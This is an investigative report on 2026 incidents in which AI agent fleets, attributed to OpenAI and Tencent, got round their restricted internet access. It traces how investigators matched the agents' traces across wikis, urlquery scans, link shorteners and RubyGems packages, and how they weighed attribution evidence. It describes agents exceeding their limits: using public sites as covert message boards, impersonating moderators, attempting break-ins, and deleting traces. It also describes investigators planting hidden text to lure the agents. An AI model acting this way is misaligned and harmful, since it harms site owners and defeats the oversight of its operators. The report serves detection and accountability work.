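In OpenAI's first response, before the report came out, a spokesperson said that the company couldn't respond to the findings because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share the report. But the spokesperson also said that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that breach. OpenAI disputed an outside expert's view that the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki amounted to hacking. In these comments, OpenAI came close to treating the agents as its own but didn't say that they were.

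On Saturday 5 September, OpenAI said that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to incidents it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish a disclosure framework within weeks. Nolan points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that the company didn't say what it had known about the wiki or when.

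Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four said that some investigators at the company had wanted to look into more of the agents' activity but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The denial did not cover resistance from anyone else or the claim that officials kept the incident quiet.

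If the researchers correctly matched the addresses in the wiki's visitor log, somebody at OpenAI was reading the wiki on 21 June, almost eleven weeks before the company's statement. The log can't show whether that person understood what the agents were doing or told anyone senior. On 7 September, the European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it wouldn't say when.

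OpenAI's statement confirmed that the agents were its own. It also supports the view that nobody had told them to use the wiki, since the company described their behaviour as unintended. OpenAI has an interest in describing it that way, but the description is consistent with what the agents wrote. The statement did not confirm other inferences, including the researchers' belief that OpenAI shut the agents down in June.

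### Following the same clues to other sites

Within hours of publication, other people were using the posts to find more. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the OpenAI agents had used. It found sites that weren't in the report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that coordinates its searches on Discord.

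By 9 September, Reuters had reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describe three kinds of match that many of them used:

- **Text.** The same string of characters appeared on the German wiki and on another site at around the same time.
- **Usernames.** The same name, or a very similar one, appeared on both.
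- **Questions.** The posts on both sites were about the same obscure topic, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

A long identical string is the strongest of these clues, because two unrelated authors would hardly ever produce one by chance. A username is convincing only if it is unusual. The questions are the weakest, since a public health student could also want to know about cancer in Iowa, but many such questions together are much more persuasive. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, on simple text-sharing sites, investigators found more than 100 messages in which agents worked together on an Iowa cancer task.

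All three kinds of match link a new site to the German wiki and only indirectly to OpenAI, so the attribution to OpenAI extends to the new site only if the match is sound. In some cases investigators also traced the activity to Azure addresses. As on the wiki, this adds little evidence.

The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008, wikis about games, a hobbyist site about text editors, and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. Investigators also found traces of the agents in link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt showed tens of thousands of requests for one campus news address.

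Slade Byrd said some of the new finds were from before or after the period in the original report. Later in September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* that a scan archive showed agent activity from as early as March.

Matching finds only agents that resemble the ones already known, because it starts from those agents' names, phrases and questions. Another company's agents, working on other tasks, would have left none of these marks, even if they had written on the same sites.

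### Why the site counts differ

Within two days, news reports gave at least five different totals for the number of affected sites.

| Who counted | Sites | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Every investigator Reuters spoke to | More than 10 | The minimum on which they agreed |
| Researchers cited by Nolan | At least 12 | Sites in addition to the German wiki |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Sites with likely agent activity |
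| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit | 18 | Previously undisclosed sites used between May and July |
| Von Arx's group | 23 | Credible finds on previously unreported sites |

The investigators may have defined a site differently. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. Counting these as one site instead of six could account for the whole difference between 18 and 23.

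They also seem to have required different amounts of evidence, so activity labeled "likely" in one list may not qualify as "credible" in another. Reuters couldn't verify every claim. Some lists probably include other people's discoveries. Von Arx warned that all the estimates were incomplete and said, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Adding the figures together would count many sites more than once, because most of the investigators identified the same core group. The fish-counting formula wouldn't give a reliable total either, even with a known overlap. Everyone started from the same published names and phrases, so their results probably overlapped more than those of independent searches would, which makes the formula's estimate too low.

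OpenAI didn't give its own number. It told Reuters that a wider review of its agents' activity was under way and hadn't yet found anything else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face breach, which doesn't rule out smaller cases. Axios reported on 10 September that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, but Reuters' account of the company's earlier statement refers to "wiki sites".

### Small finds and fake posts

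Most of the additional sites had only a few posts, and nobody had independently confirmed much of the activity. The chemistry wiki had close to 30 edits between May and July, compared with more than 15,000 on DseWiki. With so few posts, an investigator may have no conversation to read, no burst of activity to time and no visitor log to check. Axios adds that the volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company.

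The site owners may hold private logs showing where the posts came from. But Vanderbilt and the owners of several of the smaller sites did not reply to Reuters, and the University of Toronto said only that it was looking into the matter. Leitner said that OpenAI had not been in touch.

Publication also made the evidence easy to fake. From 4 September, anyone could copy the agents' names and phrases into an open wiki, and people did add fake agent posts. A search for matching text can't separate fakes from real posts, and a careful forgery would match better than a real post that an agent had worded differently.

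The best protection against imitations is the date of a post, which the wiki's server records. A post that the server dated to June can't be an imitation of a report from September. Posts from after publication need much stronger evidence, such as a server log or confirmation from the operator. Visits after publication do too, because OpenAI's staff then had an obvious reason to read the wiki, as did thousands of other people and any agents they had sent to search it.

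Some of the earlier posts are also deceptive, because the agents sometimes impersonated the site's moderators. The researchers' public data contains only what they believe agents wrote and the moderators' deletions of it. They couldn't rely on the name on each edit alone to tell agents' edits from moderators' edits.

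## Searching public logs for earlier agent activity

After the discovery on the German wiki, investigators looked for older traces of the same agents and any other agents. By the end of September, they had found some in scan archives, a link shortener and a software package registry. The oldest clear trace dates from 6 March 2026, about two months before agents first tried to edit a wiki.

### What a scan archive records

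That trace came from urlquery, a malware scanner that opens any web address submitted to it and publishes a dated report. According to *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Ali Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), anyone can search these reports, which include the page's title, a screenshot and the other addresses the browser contacted. An agent that has urlquery open a page therefore leaves a public record of which page it requested and when.

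It is harder to tell who made the request. The list of recent scans on urlquery's home page gives a network address for each scan, but that address belongs to the scanned site. Investigators have to infer who the requester was from what they asked for.

Agents' requests tend to look out of place. On 25 September the list included pages imitating Roblox, Netflix and a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, which are typical submissions to a malware scanner. A request for government trade statistics stands out in that list, as any new edit did on the dormant German wiki. But an unusual request doesn't prove that an agent made it, because a person with a script could also use a scanner to fetch data.

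### Thirty thousand scans

On 23 September Cable and colleagues released data on about 30,000 urlquery scans that agents may have requested between November 2025 and September 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published their report. The agents had used urlquery to get round limits on their web access.

Cable and colleagues distinguished higher-confidence from moderate-confidence evidence, and their reasons are clearest in the earliest scans. On 6 March an apparent agent tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics, and when one approach failed it tried a more elaborate one. An ordinary script would more likely have repeated the same request or stopped. From mid-April the most elaborate of these approaches appeared in thousands of scans, many of them aimed at data sources the wiki agents also used.

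The November scans are weaker evidence. They came in bursts, mostly involved simpler methods, and were for old theme-park statistics and Thai government data. Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents were responsible, but they note that the requests look like work on an assigned task and involve sources that recur in later scans. A student or a data-collecting script could have produced much the same pattern. Running the same search on scans from 2022, before such agents existed, would help settle this. If it also found similar bursts, the November evidence would be very weak.

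The figure of 30,000 is best treated as a count of candidate scans, because a label such as "moderate confidence" doesn't specify what share really came from agents. The latest scans may also include some by volunteers' agents. The scans run to 16 September, twelve days after the wiki report came out, and by then volunteers were sending their own agents to look for traces.

### From a scan to a known fleet

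Among the scans, Cable and colleagues found attempts to break into three data providers' websites in May and June. They linked two of these, against the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the wiki fleet because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They didn't link the third, against a University of New Mexico library. The timing is the most persuasive evidence, because the main technique in the scans almost disappeared on the day the wiki activity stopped. On the day the report appeared, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

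In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, volunteer investigator Rowan H-J (2026) counted more than 16,500 urlquery scans of the statistics site of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, between 13 April and 19 June. If Transluce's data includes all of these, one website accounts for more than half of the 30,000 scans, and the total is a poor measure of how many different sites the agents targeted.

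Wiki edits and access logs indirectly link the urlquery scans to OpenAI. On 6 June, urlquery scanned UNCTAD's plastics-trade data at 21:06 and 22:40 UTC. At 23:20, a user named PublicDataResearchAgentT93214 created a page listing the exact URLs from those scans on FractalWiki, another of the affected wikis. The wikis' access logs show that this page, along with other edits and searches about UNCTAD, came from 54 Microsoft Azure network addresses. Of these, 45 had also been used to edit DseWiki, where OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own.

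The network addresses connect the two wikis to each other, but not to urlquery. The evidence for that connection is the matching web addresses and the 40-minute gap, which together are convincing for the scans on 6 June. Most of the 16,500 scans took place on other days, some almost eight weeks earlier. The evidence for those is their similar targets and methods, and labels such as "OAI_META_1312" in some of the requests. Rowan H-J considers it highly likely that OpenAI's agents made the scans, but could only guess what questions the agents were trying to answer.

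A second archive that saves pages on request, Portugal's Arquivo.pt, had recorded even more requests. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. More than 10,000 included a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted a single question from DeepSearchQA, a public test of how well AI systems find information online. The question asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

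A match with a test question is good evidence that an AI system was taking the test, but poor evidence of which company ran the system, because Google published DeepSearchQA for anyone to use. The tags point to OpenAI, but only about 5% of the requests had one, so a search for the tags alone would have missed the rest.

Cable and colleagues were more cautious about 899 requests to Canada's national archives on 28 May and 9 June for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The tactics and dates resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to the company.

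### What two days of searching could establish

In late September, Ali Majid and colleagues at Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates security incidents, spent 48 hours studying the same activity. They used only public data, including urlquery reports, pages saved by Arquivo.pt and the wiki posts. They concluded that somebody, possibly as part of a test, had given the agents research tasks that included finding health, trade and university statistics.

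The records also showed agents probing the websites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Agents reached pre-release test versions of some sites, and some of these returned data. As far as Ali Majid and colleagues know, all of that data was already public. On a climate-data site, they found attempts to open files that could reveal non-public information, but no sign that any attempt had worked.

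They could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records that were erased or inaccessible. Cable and colleagues had the same difficulty with urlquery, since they couldn't see private scans or anything the agents did through other services. Although a surviving record can prove that an agent reached a page, the lack of one doesn't prove that it didn't. Both teams' reports of finding no successful break-in therefore apply only to the public evidence.

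The sites' owners could check their own logs. The Department of Education said it had seen no effect on its services, but that doesn't fully establish whether anyone had obtained extra data.

### The Hugging Face links

The clearest confirmation from a site's owner came from the July break-in at Hugging Face. Three people at a startup called Parse began the investigation after learning on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched scan archives for related activity and found a scan of about a dozen short links. The links contained encoded fragments that the investigators reassembled into a program for exploring Hugging Face's internal network.

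They then collected the link shortener's records from the period of the attack. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents created almost a million links, from which the team reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other items in two weeks. Each item took about twelve links, so counting links greatly overstates the number of separate actions.

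Hugging Face confirmed that the items matched ones from its own investigation. This confirmation is much stronger evidence than a similar name or target, because the company could compare the public traces with private records of the attack. The company had known that the agents used link shorteners, but it had not known about these links, which had stayed public for more than two months.

Outsiders can check only part of the work. The investigators released a preliminary dataset without credentials, personal information or details of Hugging Face's systems, and they withheld the names of the link shorteners and any material they had not decoded. These precautions are sensible when stolen credentials are involved, but they prevent an independent count. The collection may also be incomplete, because the agents had tried to delete some of their traces.

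The Parse team had been following the agents from the German wiki, but collusion.wiki describes that fleet as probably distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The team's search for the wiki fleet had led to the other fleet because both had used public web services that leave records.

### Two thousand Ruby packages

RubyGems is the main registry for code packages in the Ruby programming language. On 12 May it stopped accepting new accounts for four days because of a flood of suspicious packages. Security companies named the incident GemStuffer but were puzzled by its purpose, since the packages were collecting documents that UK local councils had already published.

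Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. The first had appeared on 5 May, more than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May, and another 83 arrived on 18 June. RubyGems had removed more than 500 as malicious.

Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as the author. Kitts and colleagues ran some of them through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which rated them as entirely AI-generated. This result adds little, because human attackers also use language models to write code. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, found the resemblance to the wiki agents most persuasive, since those agents had retrieved similar files by similar means. That seems right, because an outsider could hardly have imitated the wiki agents' habits in May, four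 months before the public learned about them, whereas anyone could have typed "oai".

Kitts and colleagues analyzed only the public packages and had no access to the models' reasoning, so they don't know why the agents chose RubyGems or whether an attempt to steal users' access keys succeeded. Kovacs (2026) writes in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was looking into the report by mid-September.

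Security researchers had been discussing these packages since May. By September they had the wiki posts to compare them with.

### Working outward from a known fleet

As in the search for more wikis, investigators mostly looked for a mark of known agents in other public archives. They then dated each match from the archive's own records and decided how confident they were that it belonged to the same fleet. The table compares the main results.

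| Public record | Items | Earliest date | Best link to known agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| urlquery scans | About 30,000 | 6 March, possibly November 2025 | Same targets, and a sharp fall on the same day |
| Arquivo.pt requests to the Department of Education | More than 200,000 | 17 June | "oai" tags on about 5% |
| Ruby packages | More than 2,000 | 5 May | Same kind of task as on the wiki |
| Short links | Almost a million | July | Match with Hugging Face's records |

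The items are too different to add together. One attempt to retrieve a table of statistics could produce a single scan or hundreds of requests, and no row includes a count of agents.

As with the wikis, this method is more likely to find agents that resemble those already known. Most of the finds from September involve OpenAI, but investigators had begun with OpenAI's agents and were often searching for its name. The finds therefore can't show that other companies' agents behaved better.

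Searching for a kind of behaviour instead of a name reduces this bias. By 14 October Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed an apparent new task, marked "Model and operator unknown", in which agents used urlquery to search five archives of historical newspapers. It also listed cases involving MiniMax, GLM and Grok models during runs of public tests. In the same month Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, described agents on Tencent's cloud service that they had found through urlquery. But broader searches will produce more false matches, because it is harder to rule out a person or an ordinary script without a distinctive name or phrase.

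Even a search by behaviour can find only agents that use services with public records. Fetterman (2026) explains in *The Great Escape*, an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos, that OpenAI's agents used public websites as makeshift infrastructure because their internet access was restricted. An agent with ordinary internet access would not need a malware scanner to open a page of statistics.

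Fetterman thinks some of the agents' behavior patterns may also appear in deliberate attacks. The agents worked in bursts, pausing while the model reasoned, and labelled their work in ways that can show how they divided it up. But attackers increasingly run agents on their own infrastructure, which removes some of the public traces. The bursts and pauses might then be visible only to the victim.

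Fetterman also describes the OpenAI activity as "fully traceable through public records", which is too strong. Ali Majid and colleagues found that some records no longer existed, and Fetterman dates the start of the activity to June, three months after the first clear urlquery scans.

Site owners can search records that outsiders never see. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it had examined its websites after the September reports. It said OpenAI's agents had made edits, generated heavy traffic and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. The edits were public, but nobody outside the foundation had reported them on such busy wikis.

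## How far evidence can identify who runs an agent

Attributing an agent's activity can mean naming the language model, the harness that connects it to its tools, the company whose servers the agent runs on, or the operator. Investigators often know one of these but not another.

Knowing which model an agent uses doesn't identify its harness. Pasquini and colleagues described two attacks that used DeepSeek's models, one through a harness called Hermes Agent and the other through DeepSeek's own harness. Knowing the harness doesn't identify the host either. Browser Use, for example, can run on a laptop or on its maker's servers, and Fayolle and colleagues tested it on both. The host doesn't identify the operator, because anyone can rent a server from a provider such as Microsoft Azure, where much of the activity on the German wiki came from.

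Identifying the operator directly from the model works no better. In July 2026 the security company Hunt.io described an intruder who had used Claude Code and DeepSeek in break-ins across four countries. Hunt.io also found commercial AI models among the tools used in a separate campaign, described in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). In both cases Hunt.io describes the operator as Chinese-speaking, which is true of more than a billion people.

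### The fleet on Tencent Cloud

A fleet that ran on the cloud service of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, shows how far public evidence can get on all four. It was active from 28 September to 8 October 2026. Volunteers from Swarmchasers noticed it during a hackathon, when Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, became the most scanned site on urlquery. *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reported preliminary findings on 4 October, and Eicher and colleagues published the full report ten days later.

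The agents had to find out, for example, which entrance most Amap users choose when navigating to Chengdu Zoo. On 4 October, the busiest day, urlquery recorded 1,810 scans covering 213 places, with up to 14 runs under way at once. The agents tried to get round Amap's access restrictions and mostly failed.

Press reports give very different totals because they count different things. *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图* (岳, 2026) reports 2,599 scans and at least 35,300 requests to Amap up to 5 October, or about 14 requests per scan. *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports 2,818 attempts for the whole period.

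The evidence that the agents were hosted on Tencent Cloud is strong. They collected results in temporary online inboxes, which recorded the network address they were created from. Perez and colleagues traced 14 of the 15 inboxes they could read to Tencent Cloud. 岳 gives a later figure of 17 out of 17, so the investigators may have decided that the one exception didn't belong to the fleet. But Tencent Cloud rents servers to outside customers, and any of them could have run the agents.

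The name of the agents' sandbox, the closed environment in which their code ran, is more specific evidence. Their direct requests passed through a proxy, a server that relays traffic, which added its own name, "hysandbox-ats". According to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026), Tencent had obtained a security certificate on 18 August for a group of Tencent Cloud addresses containing "hysandbox". "HY" is also the prefix of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models. Normally, only someone who controls a domain can get a certificate for it. An impostor could still have copied the name, since anyone can give a proxy any name, but it is hard to see why anyone would plant such an obscure clue before there was an investigation.

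The time zone is weaker evidence of who runs the agents. Some agents put the date in labels in their code, and late in the day by Universal Time (UTC), these labels already had the next day's date. This matches the time in China, which is eight hours ahead of UTC, but Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia use the same time. An operator anywhere might also set an agent's clock to Chinese time for questions about Chinese zoos.

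Guessing the operator's location from the hours of activity would have given the wrong continent. In Perez and colleagues' figures for 28 to 30 September, 138 of the 174 scans took place between 18:00 and midnight UTC, which is 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in Beijing but 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. in California.

The task looked like a test. According to 钛媒体's *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026), each run concerned a single place, some programs accepted figures that were 30 days old, and only five recorded runs obtained the entrance shares. A company collecting map data to sell would have wanted far more data. The investigators suspected a link to Hy-LifeSearch, a search test that Tencent had listed in the documentation for its Hy4 model but never published. Because the test was unpublished, they could not compare its questions with the agents' questions. A match would have been strong evidence of who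 ran the agents, since few people outside Tencent could have had the questions.

A Tencent team and a Chinese customer of Tencent Cloud would both have used Tencent's addresses and probably Chinese time. Only the sandbox name and the possible link to the test helped distinguish between them, and these made Tencent the likely operator. The case for its Hunyuan team in particular depended on a two-letter prefix and a test that outsiders could not see.

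Perez and colleagues nevertheless called the fleet "likely from Tencent Hy". The summary of Downing (2026) in *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* went further and linked the proxy's name to Tencent's Hunyuan models. A sandbox's name may show who built it, but not which model is running inside. FintecDaily was more careful and wrote that the evidence could not prove that Tencent had operated the agents.

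### Tencent's response

Tencent had not formally answered the investigators' questions when the full report came out, according to 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026). A person close to the company had told the investigators that the agents belonged to a temporary research project, which tested how well other companies' models could browse the web and answer questions and had since ended. The team responsible was separate from Hunyuan's developers. An insider gave 岳 the same account, but the two sources may have been the same person.

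On 16 October, Tencent's Hunyuan unit said on X that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models, not Hunyuan models. According to The Straits Times, Hunyuan said its review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. The company came close to describing a technical fault in the English wording quoted by Amir (2026) in *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*. It also promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring of its agents.

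Some newspapers misreported this statement. 凤凰网's *腾讯云声明：AI智能体越狱事件属意外，与混元无关，已加强控制与监控* (2026) attributed it to Tencent Cloud. 韦's *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？* (2026) attributed it to Hunyuan but reported that the unit denied the activity came from Tencent Cloud, which would contradict the evidence from the inboxes. The Straits Times' version is more likely to be right because it agrees with what the insider had said.

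The statement confirms that Tencent was the operator. It contradicts the early press interpretation of which model was involved, but fits the rest of the evidence reasonably well. AI developers often test competitors' models for comparison, so a sandbox with Hunyuan's prefix could easily have contained another company's model. However, Tencent has an obvious interest in saying the model wasn't its own, and outsiders can't check which models it ran.

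### Agents that called themselves Claude

By the time of the preliminary report, 211 scans had the word "claude" in their labels. 钛媒体 reports that the share was 19% in the investigators' later analysis. When the investigators exchanged messages with some of the agents, several also said they were Anthropic's Claude or were running in Claude Code.

FintecDaily treats this as lying. Eicher and colleagues think the agents were probably mistaken, which is more plausible. The labels were in the agents' own working code, where there was nobody to deceive, and the first appeared on 30 September, before anyone was investigating. A model also can't look up its own name, so it gives the one that its instructions and training make likely. A model trained on text that includes Claude's answers may well call itself Claude.

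The main evidence that the agent was not Claude is the style of its code, which most resembled that of Hy4 and of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The labels are only weak evidence for Claude. Eicher and colleagues found that Claude puts its name in a label once it has mentioned the name in the conversation. If other models do the same, a label just repeats what the agent has already said about itself.

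Some of the agents could still have been Claude. A style comparison picks the closest match among known models, and it was often wrong in Pasquini and colleagues' decoy tests. Tencent's statement doesn't rule Claude out, because Claude is also a third-party model. An evaluation of third-party models would probably include several, so the closest match for the whole fleet may not be the model used in every run. Perez and colleagues wrote that the fleet was "almost certainly not Claude", while the full report says only that the agents were likely mistaken.

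What a self-given name is worth depends on how often other models give the same name. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of Claude runs that give the name "Claude" / share of other runs that give it)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is Claude, and that Claude identifies itself as Claude in 95% of runs. If other models call themselves Claude in 1% of runs, an agent's claim to be Claude raises the chance to 91%. If they do so in 20% of runs, the chance rises only to 35%. If none of the agents in this fleet were Claude, the fleet is closer to the second case.

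Agents usually named their models correctly in the decoy tests, but a fleet would be right far less often if most of its agents ran on a model that gets its own name wrong.

### Exchanging messages with the fleet

After the preliminary report came out, the investigators found a comment in one of the fleet's inboxes that used the word "fleet", their own term for the agents. They took this as a sign that the agents were reading about themselves, so they added text to the report's web page, invisible to human readers, advertising a free service for fetching Amap data. They ran the service with the help of a Claude agent. By their account, no one other than an operator had communicated with a running fleet of rogue agents before.

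钛媒体 reports that about ten requests arrived, asking about places such as Chengdu Zoo and Beijing World Park. The investigators replied with questions. One agent described itself as an automated research agent whose operator was checking a single public fact. It later said it was in a restricted Tencent sandbox and declined to give technical details for security reasons. The agents disagreed about whether they were taking a test, and one denied belonging to any fleet.

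These messages added little to the attribution. The agent that named Tencent's sandbox had apparently found the service through a web page that also named the sandbox, so it may have been repeating what it had read. Agents that called themselves Claude may have been doing the same, because the page discussed the "claude" labels. The most useful new information was about the task. An agent that seeks confirmation of one fact and stops once it has it fits a test better than a data-collection scheme.

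The investigators also weren't certain who wrote the comment containing the word "fleet". On 5 October a third party had left a note in one of the fleet's inboxes, citing the preliminary report and advising the operator to change its infrastructure, so the comment could have come from another outsider. The requests for map data are more convincing, though a hoaxer could have read the hidden text in the page's source and written one.

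A more serious objection is that the investigators changed what they were studying. They offered the agents a new way to get an answer, and at least one agent declared its task complete after using their data as confirmation. If the agents were taking a test, this could have affected the results. It could also have prolonged some runs or encouraged agents to trust unknown services. The third party's note may have had an effect too. The fleet's activity stopped 38 minutes after the note appeared and resumed about eight hours later. Perez and colleagues doubt that the note changed the fleet's infrastructure, because the agents kept using the same inbox until it was full.

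The objection doesn't apply to the inboxes created by 4 October, the proxy's name, the dates or the first "claude" labels, because they all predate the report. Anything the agents wrote after reading the report needs the same caution as wiki posts dated after the OpenAI story broke. The investigators could have reduced the problem by asking their questions before publishing the sandbox's name.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake

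The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest for identifying an operator.

| Evidence | Who could forge it | How easily it misleads by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Self-given name | Anyone | Easily, because models misstate their own names |
| Writing style | Someone who can make one model imitate another | Easily, because related models write alike |
| Address range | Anyone who rents a server there | Easily, because unrelated customers share it |
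| Internal host name | Someone who knows the name and controls a server | Rarely |
| Operator's confirmation | Hardly anyone, if it comes through an official channel | Hardly ever |

This ranking would change for other questions. An address range is very good evidence of the hosting company, since the inboxes recorded where requests really came from. It ranks in the middle only because many customers share a host. Writing style is not direct evidence of who the operator is, but the decoy tests suggest it is harder to fake than a name.

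Internal host names are strong evidence only while they are obscure. Before 4 October, few people outside Tencent would have had reason to know the word "hysandbox". Now anyone can name a proxy after it, so finding the name in a new fleet would be much weaker evidence unless a certificate or an address supported it.

A company's confirmation is most credible when it embarrasses the company. Tencent had little to gain from admitting that its agents had misbehaved on a rival's website, so that admission is convincing. Its statements that no Hunyuan model was involved and that nobody had deliberately targeted Amap served its interests, so they need independent support. OpenAI's acknowledgement of the wiki agents also combines a credible admission with self-serving claims that need such support. An anonymous confirmation, like that of the operator behind MJ Rathbun, is weaker still because it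 doesn't come through an official channel.

Nobody is known to have forged anything in the Tencent case. A model probably output the wrong name for itself, and readers mistook a sandbox's name for a model's. An investigator who looked only for deliberate deception would have missed both errors.

### Identifiers tied to an accountable party

Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers, which would make much of this investigation unnecessary. When an agent made a payment, for example, the company providing the agent would send the bank a unique ID for it, perhaps with confirmation that the agent met certain security standards. Shamir (2024), in *AI Agents*, describes a fuller version by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, in which the ID also leads to the system's documentation, its past incidents and its links to other AI systems. If one agent started several others, their IDs would show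 the chain of responsibility.

A signed web request shows only which published key the sender used. An identifier of this kind would lead to someone who has to answer for the agent. The investigators of the Tencent fleet spent ten days trying to establish who that was.

An ID that links an agent's actions reduces its user's privacy. An agent that pays somebody's bills and books their medical appointments leaves a record of their life, and the ID makes that record easier to read. Chan and colleagues warn that whoever collects such data could use it for surveillance or sell it. Services might also refuse agents that don't come from approved companies, leaving people stuck with agents that serve them badly.

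Two proposals would protect users but limit what an investigator could learn. One would require identifiers only where the stakes are high, such as in finance and law, so it would not have covered questions about zoo entrances. The other would record that an agent used a tool but not what it entered.

The scheme is weakest against operators who don't take part, such as people who run agents on their own hardware. Chan and colleagues propose two partial remedies. Cloud companies could investigate unusually large uses of computing power, and services could require a digital signature before dealing with an agent. The first remedy depends on the host being willing to investigate its customer, and in the Tencent case the host and the customer were the same company. It also misses small fleets, and the fleet in that case never had more than 14 runs active at once in the preliminary data.

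The second works for a bank, which can turn away anyone who doesn't identify themselves. A public website usually can't do this, because its human visitors have no identifier either.

Identifiers can also be lost in transit. Many of the fleet's requests reached Amap from urlquery's browser, so an ID attached by Tencent would have stopped at urlquery unless urlquery passed it on. An ID that stopped there could still have helped, because urlquery publishes its scans. Tencent says it didn't intend its agents to behave as they did, and an operator that doesn't intend such behavior has no reason to remove an identifier in advance.

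## Whether public data gave warning in time

A public trace works as a warning only if somebody outside the company understands it soon enough, ideally while the agents are still active. The table gives the detection lag for four cases from 2026. The lag ends at the first public report, because investigators rarely say exactly when they first recognised an agent.

| Case | First clear trace | First public report | Lag | Agents' activity by then |
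|---|---|---|---|---|
| urlquery scans | 6 March | 23 September | 201 days | Latest known scan a week earlier |
| DseWiki | 24 May | 4 September | 103 days | Last edit 64 days earlier |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 16 July | 7 days | Attack over for three days |
| Tencent Cloud fleet | 28 September | 4 October | 6 days | Still running |

These figures depend on the start and end points chosen. Counting from Cable and colleagues' weaker evidence of November 2025 would extend the lag for urlquery to about ten months. Perez and colleagues published preliminary findings on the Tencent fleet after six days, but the full report came after 16 days and Tencent's acknowledgement after 18.

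The Hugging Face attack is the only case that the victim reported. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed this attack and similar incidents in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). According to the review, Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defences to detect the intrusion, and had contained it before going public on 16 July. A victim without such defences might have taken much longer to detect the intrusion.

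Only the Tencent report appeared while the agents were certainly still at work, but the other traces could have served as a warning of later trouble. Agents were writing on DseWiki 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and the first clear urlquery scan came 125 days before it. These traces would have shown that agents were getting round the limits on their internet access. They wouldn't have pointed to the target, because a different fleet probably carried out the attack.

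### Seen but not understood

DseWiki's moderator noticed the agents' posts on 2 June, nine days after the first one, and cleaned them up as spam, according to Willison. The mistake was reasonable because the early posts were mostly lists of links. Anyone who had recognised the posts as the work of agents on 2 June would have had two weeks' notice of the burst in which the agents made most of their edits, but public recognition took another 94 days.

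Similarly, RubyGems reacted to the suspicious packages within a week, about four months before anyone publicly linked them to OpenAI's agents.

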